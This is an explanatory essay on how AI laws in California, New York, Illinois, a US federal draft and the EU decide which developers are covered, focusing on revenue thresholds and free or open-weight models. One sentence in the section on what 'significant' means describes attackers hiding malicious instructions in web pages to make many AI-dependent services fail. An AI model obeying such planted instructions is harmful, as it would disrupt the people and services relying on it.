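# Deciding which AI developers a law covers when their models are given away free

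## How coverage tests work and how free models are paid for

A coverage test is the part of a law that decides which people or companies must obey it. Most regulatory laws have one, usually based on a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gives two American examples. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets.

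Laws on advanced AI work in the same way. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million a year. A revenue threshold is easy to apply to a company that sells access to its models but much harder to apply to one that gives them away, because it may release a powerful system to millions of people while earning little from it.

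Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They concede that thresholds are crude. A threshold draws a sharp line through a risk that rises gradually, so a developer that trains a model with 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations is no safer than one that uses 1.01 × 10²⁶, yet only the second has duties under SB 53. The quantity is also a proxy for risk, chosen partly because officials can measure it.

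Under California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

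### Why laws exempt small developers

The plainest reason for a revenue test is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose that writing a safety framework, testing against it and keeping the records costs $2 million a year. That is 20 percent of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million, but only 0.2 percent for a company that brings in $1 billion. California legislators added a revenue condition to SB 53 to avoid an excessive burden on smaller start-ups, according to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

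*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives two more reasons to exempt small companies. Rules that only large companies can afford push a market toward concentration, so an exemption protects competition as well as the exempt firms. Regulators also have few people who understand frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), and every small firm the law covers takes up some of their attention.

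A third argument assumes that small developers pose less danger because they do not build the most capable models. For some years this assumption was close to true. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, pointed out that the models trained with the most computation cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a law aimed at them would automatically exempt small developers. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), progress in that period came mainly from scale, which required scarce chips and energy, so a government could find out who was making progress by tracking those resources.

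That assumption has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed that month. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organization can develop a hugely influential model. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature describes sparing smaller companies "behind the frontier", but concedes that such companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may be necessary.

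### Two ways to give a model away

The models at issue are foundation models, which SB 53 defines as models that are trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

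Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count rather than a rate per second. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of weights in use at a time and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. According to Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion weights at a time and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of the threshold in SB 53.

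A developer can make a model free in two ways. The first is hosted use, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or website at no charge. Hosted use also includes requests that other companies' software sends to the model through an API, though developers normally charge for those. The host knows how many accounts it has and pays to run the model for every answer. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates OpenAI's cost of running its models at $8.4 billion in 2025.

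Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights. Anyone may then download this open-weight model and run it on machines the developer does not control, which is third-party use. The developer pays for training but for almost none of the running. It may know how often people downloaded the files from its own page, but it has no list of users or record of what they do, and it cannot turn the model off.

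If a coverage test is based on the number of users, the host of a free chatbot can supply that number, but the publisher of free weights may not know it.

### Who pays for a free model

A developer that gives its model away still has to pay for training and staff, so the money comes from someone other than users. Only some sources of that money count as revenue for the developer.

Advertising supports ChatGPT, the largest free product. OpenAI shows advertisements to many people who use it without paying, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the resulting income reached an annualized $1 billion by late August, less than 200 days after the advertisements began. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the same announcement, so this is less than a dollar a year per user. It is about 7 percent of the $14.1 billion that Sacra expects OpenAI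 to spend on running its models in 2026. But the business is growing fast. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Paid services sold alongside the free product bring in far more. OpenAI sells consumer subscriptions, enterprise contracts and API access, and the free tier introduces people to them. A publisher of open weights can similarly sell a hosted version to customers who would rather not run the model on their own machines. Income from both advertising and paid services counts as revenue in the ordinary sense, so a developer that relies on them will exceed a revenue threshold once it is successful enough, though possibly long after its model has become popular.

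Nvidia gives models away to help sell its chips. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents who lead the Nemotron project and its more than 500 technical staff, told Interconnects that the project is a business decision, not charity. Building models shows Nvidia which kinds of computation its next chips must speed up, which its customers will not fully disclose. Free models also enlarge the market for those chips. At Nvidia, Catanzaro said, "the model is not the thing that runs our business, it's the systems." International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) covers the August release of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which companies may download, modify and use without payment or permission. Martindale's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (2026) reports the launch of Nemotron 4 in December. Nvidia's chip sales put its annual revenue far above $500 million.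 A separate laboratory with the same models and no chips to sell might have no revenue. If a rich parent company owned that laboratory, its coverage would depend on whether the law counted the parent's sales.

Investors can fund a developer for years. In August 2026 Nvidia invested $1 billion in Poolside, a start-up that intends to build open models to rival the world's best, and agreed to pay another $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to its model-building technology, according to *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Both payments can fund the same work, but only the license fee counts as revenue, because the investment buys shares. OpenAI also depends on outside capital, despite its sales. It projects negative free cash flow of $278 billion over 2026–2030, meaning it expects to spend that much more than it takes in, according to a September 2026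 *Financial Times* report cited by Sacra.

Nonprofit institutes pay for their models with grants and gifts. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen established one such institute, the Allen Institute for AI. Catanzaro credits it with leading the way in open research.

State support can be money or access to computers. SB 53 includes a small example of the latter, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to the same Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, again titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the planning starts only once the Legislature appropriates money for it, and the University of California may accept private donations toward the cluster. If a state lends a developer computing time, it covers one of the developer's largest expenses without giving the developer any money. A revenue test would miss this support, and so would a spending test that counted only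 what the developer itself paid.

### What "significant" can mean

Most people would agree that a law on advanced AI should cover only the significant developers, but "significant" can mean at least four different things.

One basis for coverage is a model's capacity to cause severe harm. SB 53 defines this precisely as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain types, including expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Money and popularity don't matter under this approach, because a dangerous model is dangerous from the day its weights go online. The natural measure is a test of what the model can do, but such tests come late. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous test result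 brings a developer under the law, developers have a reason not to run the test. Training compute has been used instead.

A developer can also be significant because many people depend on its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies use every day. An attacker who hides malicious instructions in web pages could make many services fail at once, even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. A coverage test for this risk should measure how much the model is used and also consider what it is used for, since a million people who screen job applicants with it depend on it more than ten million who ask it for recipes.

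Or the drafter may mean that a developer can afford to comply. SB 53 suggests this when it directs officials to keep the definition of a "large frontier developer" fitted to "well-resourced" developers. Revenue and spending are both signs of resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample language that would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The choice between revenue and spending matters a lot for a developer of free models, because it can pay for a compliance department with investors' money instead of customers' money.

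The last idea is market power, a developer's ability to worsen its terms or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Competition authorities usually start assessing it by looking at a company's share of sales, but that share means little when the product is free.

A developer can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on a frontier model and publishes the weights. It can cause severe harm and can afford to comply, but it has no revenue and, in the first week, few users. Suppose a start-up of ten people builds a free app on a modest model and attracts 80 million users a month. Many people depend on it, but it is neither rich nor able to cause a catastrophe. A supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales that trains a small model to forecast its orders is rich, but its model is neither dangerous nor widely relied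 on. A revenue threshold on its own would cover the supermarket and miss the other two.

### Four families of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues group the available measures by what they describe. For each group, they give a possible AI rule and an existing rule from another field as examples.

| What the threshold describes | Possible rule for AI | Existing rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Workplaces with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs |
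| The cost | Compute-related cost of development | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of pollutants a year, depending on type, need a permit |
| The model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

The pollution permit is an odd example of a cost, since a plant emits pollution rather than spending it. The grouping is still useful because it matches the meanings of "significant" fairly well. Their main advice is to start from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue, while one worried about misuse should look at test results, and one worried about large-scale disruption should look at impact.

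They are wary of relying only on tests based on properties of the developer. By headcount, leading AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may look small, while a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI looks big. They would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to pick out developers for a closer look. They think risk tests and impact best fit the purposes of safety law, but there is no agreement on which risk tests to trust, and the developer of an open model often lacks information on its impact. SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It uses compute as a filter, but then selects among the remaining developers by revenue, which is a property of the developer. The revenue test makes sense as a way to spare start-ups, but it picks out the dangerous developers only if those with more revenue are also more dangerous.

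### Criteria for judging a measure

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's key definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed much the same criteria a few months earlier and explained why each one matters.

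The duties a law can usefully impose depend on when developers can tell that it covers them. A developer can estimate its training compute while budgeting, but it learns its test results only after training and its number of users only after release. A rule on handling training data is of little use if the developer learns a year later that the rule applied. Finding out late is a bigger problem with open weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

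Complexity covers both the difficulty of the measurement and the lack of agreement on how to make it. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute includes the work of a training run that failed and had to restart. Two honest developers could answer differently and end up on opposite sides of the coverage threshold.

Outside verification matters because a developer that decides for itself whether a law applies may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies judged their own coverage and researchers found widespread "null compliance". Anyone can download a free open-weight model and repeat the tests of its capabilities, which is seldom possible with a closed model, but hardly anyone can count the open model's users.

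The clause should also include a fourth criterion, resistance to avoidance. Verification catches a developer that reports a false number, but a developer can also arrange its affairs so that the true number is low. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep models just below a compute threshold if the counting rules leave room. A company might also move its laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing, or charge for a companion product and call the model free. A measure resists avoidance well when a developer can lower the number only by reducing the thing the law is concerned with. Headcount does badly, since a company can quickly replace employees with contractors. The number of people who use a model does much better, because few developers would turn users away to escape a reporting duty, but it is also one of the last numbers that anyone can know.

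## What revenue thresholds catch and what they miss

New York and Illinois have copied the two thresholds in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) almost word for word. In all three states, a developer above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

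As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. It took effect on January 1, as Anthropic noted when it announced its compliance plan. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) its current form. It replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendment became law on March 27, 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*) and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties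 start a year later.

A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, has a second revenue threshold. Under the state laws, compute alone makes a company a frontier developer, but the draft also requires more than $50 million in gross revenue (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026 to collect comments before formally introducing it (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Many observers thought at the time that it was unlikely to get through committee or the House (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

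### Which duties depend on revenue

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses, supported languages and types of output, and any restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. These duties apply whether or not the developer charges for the model. The laws define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes posting free weights online.

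Large developers must do the expensive work. Their safety frameworks must cover ten topics, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors. They must also summarize their risk assessments in their reports on new models, and must normally submit a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

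In the table, "all" means every developer above the compute threshold, and "large" means only those that also exceed $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All | All | All | Above $50 million |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours | Above $50 million, within 15 days |
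| Do not punish staff who report dangers | All | No such duty | All | AI companies generally |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Large | No such duty | Large | No such duty |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 | Large |
| Hire an independent auditor | No such duty | No such duty | Large, yearly from 2028 | Large, every six months |
| File ownership details with the regulator | No such duty | Large | Large | No such duty |

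The penalties also depend on revenue, since in all three states they apply only to large developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and those of New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but none of the three acts sets a fine for it. California does let courts award legal fees to employees who successfully sue over retaliation, while the New York and Illinois acts give private citizens no right to sue. Other laws may give the attorneys general some power over smaller developers, but under these acts alone, smaller developers' compliance is close to voluntary.

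### How $100 million became $500 million

Until July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. The bill placed all its duties on anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it allowed the state's attorney general to revise that definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then secured an amendment that limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee presented this as a response to Bommasani and colleagues, who had called compute an imperfect basis for coverage. This was odd, because they had also cautioned against tests based on developer size.

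The committee took the figure from Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published nine days before the hearing. The paper gave two examples of a possible cutoff, about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally, and it asked start-ups for their views. The amendment used only the revenue test and left out the spending test, which would have covered a developer with a large budget and no sales.

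Amendments of September 5, 2025, raised the figure to $500 million. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no separate reason for that number. The changes since July also removed mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, replaced the attorney general's power to revise the definition with yearly advice to the Legislature, and created the two tiers. The committee explained that better-resourced developers would have stricter duties, while all frontier developers would keep some basic ones.

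A developer with no revenue would have had every duty under the original bill and none after the July amendment. Under the final law it has the short list of duties, so the law is stricter for such a developer than the July version was, even though the threshold is five times higher.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected, telling the committee that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", since a small company can build a dangerous model. These groups represent large technology companies, which have a commercial interest in seeing smaller rivals covered, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This is a good reason for a revenue test in a law with no other filter. But SB 53's revenue test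 matters only for developers that have already trained a model above the compute threshold, or have started to, so it no longer matters how likely they were to build one.

### The case for revenue

Companies already calculate their revenue for investors and tax authorities, and outside auditors check the accounts of every listed company, while no comparable profession audits training compute. The previous year's total is fixed on January 1, so a developer that plans to release a model in June can know in advance which tier it will be in. Revenue thresholds therefore meet the criteria of early determination and simplicity, two of those that California's Department of Technology must apply when it reviews the definitions.

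Lawmakers and lawyers also know how revenue tests work. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, for example, covers businesses whose annual gross revenues in the previous calendar year exceeded a set amount, originally $25 million. It also covers businesses with less revenue if they meet another test, such as buying, selling or sharing the personal information of enough people. SB 53's upper tier has no alternative to its revenue test.

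Revenue is also hard to hold down on purpose. A company with $495 million in sales would have to stop growing to avoid writing a framework that might cost it $2 million a year, so it would do better to comply.

The argument about start-ups is weaker here than in most fields, because a start-up must train a very large model before the revenue test affects it. The vetoed SB 1047 combined the same compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Compliance at $2 million a year would be 2 percent of $100 million. A start-up may still need that money for other things, but compliance would burden it much less than it would a ten-person firm with $10 million in sales.

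Covering developers with powerful models but little revenue would not have overwhelmed regulators so far. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those are right, the case for exempting some developers will be stronger, but more developers will probably have powerful models and little revenue.

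Even audited revenue can be hard for outsiders to check, because most AI start-ups are private and private companies do not have to publish their accounts. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement with the regulator, but a developer will file only if it considers itself large. The laws also do not list revenue among the required items, although the regulators may ask for more. A smaller problem is that a company's audited annual revenue may not cover the calendar year used in the statute. Nvidia's financial year, for example, ends in late January. The difference hardly matters for Nvidia, but it could for a company near the threshold.

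### A laboratory with no revenue

Take the laboratory that spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on a frontier model and publishes the weights. Suppose it has no affiliates, uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations for training, earns nothing in 2027 and releases the model in March 2028, when every duty in the three state laws will be in effect. It would escape the following:

- In California, it needs no safety framework, no summaries of risk assessments for this model or for models it uses internally, and no anonymous reporting channel for staff. It faces no civil penalty under the act.
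- In New York, it also needs no framework or summaries and faces no civil penalty. It doesn't have to name the investors who own 5 percent or more of it, or pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- In Illinois, it escapes everything listed for the other two states and the yearly independent audit.
- Under the federal draft, it is not a frontier developer at all. It escapes the framework and the six-monthly audits, and also the basic report and the duty to report incidents.

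Under the state laws, the laboratory's main duty on release day is to post a page of basic facts, which need not include whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to test for that risk, and without tests it has no results to misstate. Its duty to report incidents is also weaker than it looks, because California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and those in New York and Illinois depend on what the developer knows. Once the weights are public, the developer may know very little about how the model is being used.

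If the same laboratory had sold $501 million of access to a hosted version of the model in 2027, it would have every duty in the state laws, even though the model's weights and capabilities would be the same.

The federal draft could remove even the basic state duties, because for three years it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The laboratory could then be covered by neither the state rules nor the federal ones, since its revenue is too low for the federal rules to apply. Some state duties might survive, because the draft exempts laws on the distribution and use of AI, and a court could decide that a requirement to publish a report at release falls under that exemption.

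Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a test that would cover this laboratory. It applies to developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ operations if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The laboratory would qualify through its spending if more than $1 billion of the $1.2 billion fell within one year.

### What counts as gross revenue

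None of the three state laws defines "gross revenues". "Gross" normally means before costs, and none of the laws limits the total to income from AI or from customers in the state. The supermarket chain's grocery sales would therefore count in full, though its small model would keep it below the compute threshold. Anthropic's 2026 proposal avoids this problem by counting only revenue derived from AI, but someone then has to decide how much of a company's revenue that is.

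The new AI oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act and could use them to define the term. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature make changes, so a court may have to decide what the term means in a penalty case.

Money from investors does not count as revenue, because it pays for shares, but it is less clear whether interest earned on that money counts. A laboratory that keeps $1.5 billion in Treasury bills at 4 percent earns $60 million a year in interest. Companies outside finance usually record interest separately from revenue, but if "gross revenues" included it, the laboratory would exceed the federal draft's $50 million threshold even with no customers.

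Whether a grant counts as revenue may depend on who receives it. US nonprofits report contributions, gifts and grants as revenue on their annual tax return, Form 990. If revenue is defined that way, a nonprofit laboratory that receives $600 million in grants is a large frontier developer, while a start-up that raises $600 million from investors and spends it on the same model is not. It is less clear whether a government grant to a company counts, because the company may record it as other income or subtract it from its costs. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research on AI models, whatever their revenue.

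Cloud companies often give promising customers free computing in the form of cloud credits. Like computing time lent by a state, these credits add nothing to a start-up's sales. They may not count as revenue even for a nonprofit, because the instructions for Form 990 exclude donated services and the free use of equipment from contributions. A $600 million cash donation could therefore push a nonprofit laboratory over the threshold, while a donation of computing time worth the same amount might not. This distinction makes little sense in a law about training large models, since the laboratory would probably spend the cash on computing anyway.

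Advertising shown beside a free chatbot clearly counts as revenue for the company that sells it. But a developer needs a very large audience to reach the $500 million threshold this way. At a dollar a year per weekly user, slightly more than OpenAI's rate in August 2026, a developer with 400 million weekly users and no other income would earn $400 million and stay in the lower tier. Rates may rise as the business matures. At $2 per user, the developer would cross the threshold with just over 250 million users.

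Companies can also dispute whose revenue it is. Suppose an advertising agency collects $600 million from advertisers and passes $420 million to the developer. Accountants would choose between the two figures by asking who controlled the advertising space before it was sold, and in this case the answer determines whether the developer is large. With open weights, the developer may have no claim to the income. If 100 unrelated companies each run the same free model in an app and earn $20 million from advertisements, the model supports $2 billion in sales, but the developer's revenue is zero.

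### The delay built into the test

All three state laws measure revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing developer can go almost a year without the heavier duties. Suppose a start-up has no revenue in 2026, publishes a free frontier model in January 2027, starts selling a hosted version the next month, and earns $900 million by December. Its preceding-year revenue is zero throughout 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer only on January 1, 2028. Illinois's audit requirement begins 90 days later, on March 31.

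The developer of a hosted model can still fix much of this once the framework applies, by testing the model again, adding safeguards or withdrawing it. But if the start-up releases open weights in January 2027, they will have circulated for almost a year before it has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk.

A law could instead count revenue as it comes in and apply the heavier duties once the running total passes $500 million. If the start-up's sales were spread evenly from February to December, that would happen in early August 2027, almost five months sooner. The developer would no longer know its tier on January 1, and it would need time to write a framework after passing the threshold. Neither version would apply the heavier duties to the laboratory that sells nothing.

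The delay also applies when revenue falls. A developer with $700 million in revenue in 2027 and none in 2028 remains large until January 1, 2029, when it drops to the lower tier, even if millions of people still run the weights it published.

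## When free and open release takes a developer out of the rules

A law can also apply regardless of revenue. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test for developers of general-purpose models, which are roughly what the American laws call foundation models. It covers free models as well as paid ones, though developers that release their models free on certain terms are exempt from some duties. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, also applies whether or not users pay.

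### "Free of charge" in the AI Act

Developers take on duties under the AI Act when they place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment.

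The price doesn't matter, but the activity must be commercial, a term the Act does not define. EU officials usually turn to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Relevant factors include the supplier's intentions and how regularly it supplies such products. A nonprofit can therefore act commercially, while a hobbyist who occasionally shares something normally does not.

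The European Commission (2025) applied these definitions to AI in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository, opens an API or puts the model into a chatbot on a website. Internal use can also count if the developer needs the model to provide a service to others. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider. The Commission calls these examples a starting point and says each case needs its own assessment.

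The laboratory that spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on a model and publishes the weights almost certainly acts commercially, because its investors expect a return. Its lack of revenue therefore does not help it in the EU. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since the laboratory has no turnover, it could be fined up to €15 million, while the acts in California, New York and Illinois set no fine for it. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, but its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

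### What the open-source exemption removes

The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models is narrower than its name suggests. A provider that qualifies does not have to:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing for the authorities
- write documentation for companies that build the model into their own products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

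It must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, is that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They explain the articles but create no duties themselves.)

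The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model has all the ordinary duties, including the three above, and several more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. If the developer publishes the weights, the duty to prevent theft matters only until then.

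Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model and far below 10²⁵, so a model of that size can benefit from the exemption if its license qualifies. The laboratory's model can't benefit because, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it is above 10²⁵.

### Which licenses qualify

The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The Commission's guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a license:

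- a limit to research or other non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components
- a requirement for large users to get another license, for example once they exceed a certain number of monthly active users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial license for certain uses.

Meta's license for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to ask Meta for permission. This term disqualifies the license under the guidelines, even though few companies are that large. The guidelines do allow a developer to require that users credit it or share modified versions on the same terms. A developer may also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users.

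To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, describe its architecture and explain how to use it, including its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools needed to build it into other products. This information partly replaces the documentation that exempt developers do not have to provide.

### What counts as monetization

A developer also loses the exemption if it monetizes the model. The Commission treats all of the following as monetization:

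- charging for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale, while letting academics use the model free
- charging for support or other services without which the model would not work or users could not get it
- requiring users to buy training or maintenance before they get access
- offering the model only on the developer's own site and charging for access or showing paid advertisements there
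- requiring personal data in return for access, use, modification or redistribution, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it.

A developer can keep the exemption while selling optional services, such as support, extra tools or even a premium version with more advanced features, as long as people can use the model freely without buying them.

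The rule on personal data makes it harder for regulators to find out how many people use a model. A developer that asks everyone who downloads the weights to register with a name and email address, so that it can count its users, could lose the exemption because counting users is not a security purpose. The developer can still count downloads anonymously, but then it can't tell whether the same person downloaded the model ten times.

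It is also uncertain whether courts would accept the Commission's reading. The official wording on monetization, in *Recital 103*, includes "the provision of technical support or other services", even through a software platform, and makes no exception for optional services. On personal data, the recital is more generous than the guidelines because it also accepts data collection done only to improve the software's compatibility or interoperability. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, so a company that gives away weights and sells hosting cannot be sure that its exemption is safe.

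### Commercial activity in two other EU laws

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It defines making a product available in the same words as the AI Act, including "free of charge". But its recitals cover commercial activity in much more detail, and under them open-source software is not part of a commercial activity if its maker does not monetize it.

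Signs of commercial activity under the Cyber Resilience Act include charging more for support than it costs to provide, using a software platform to earn money from other services, accepting donations that exceed costs with the intention of making a profit, and requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A nonprofit's development of open-source software is not commercial if the nonprofit spends all its earnings after costs on its nonprofit aims. Company sponsorship alone does not make a project commercial.

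A company that publishes a free model as part of its business, without monetizing the model itself, is still a provider under the AI Act, but with fewer duties. It has no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not treat releasing a model without monetizing it as commercial activity. Foundations and other organizations that provide lasting support for open-source software used by businesses have lighter duties under that act as "open-source software stewards" and face no fines.

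The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. National laws based on it apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Its recitals treat supply as commercial if users pay for the software or provide personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. In principle, supply by a nonprofit is not commercial.

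If a manufacturer builds such non-commercial software into a product and a defect in the software hurts someone, the victim can claim against the manufacturer but not the software's developer. This puts the cost on a company that earns money from the product and can test it before selling it. The arrangement works less well if a criminal downloads the weights and uses them directly, because there is no manufacturer to sue.

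### One model, three developers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uploads the weights, with the code to run them, to a public repository. The license lets anyone use, change and share the model for any purpose, and nobody has to register. The table shows how the result depends on who the developer is, assuming the release counts as software under the other two laws.

| Developer | AI Act exemption under the Commission's guidelines | Commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial under the Product Liability Directive |
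|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that lives on grants | Yes | No, if it spends all earnings after costs on its nonprofit aims | No, in principle |
| Start-up that sells hosting | Yes, if hosting is optional | Probably | Yes for paid hosting, unclear for the free weights |
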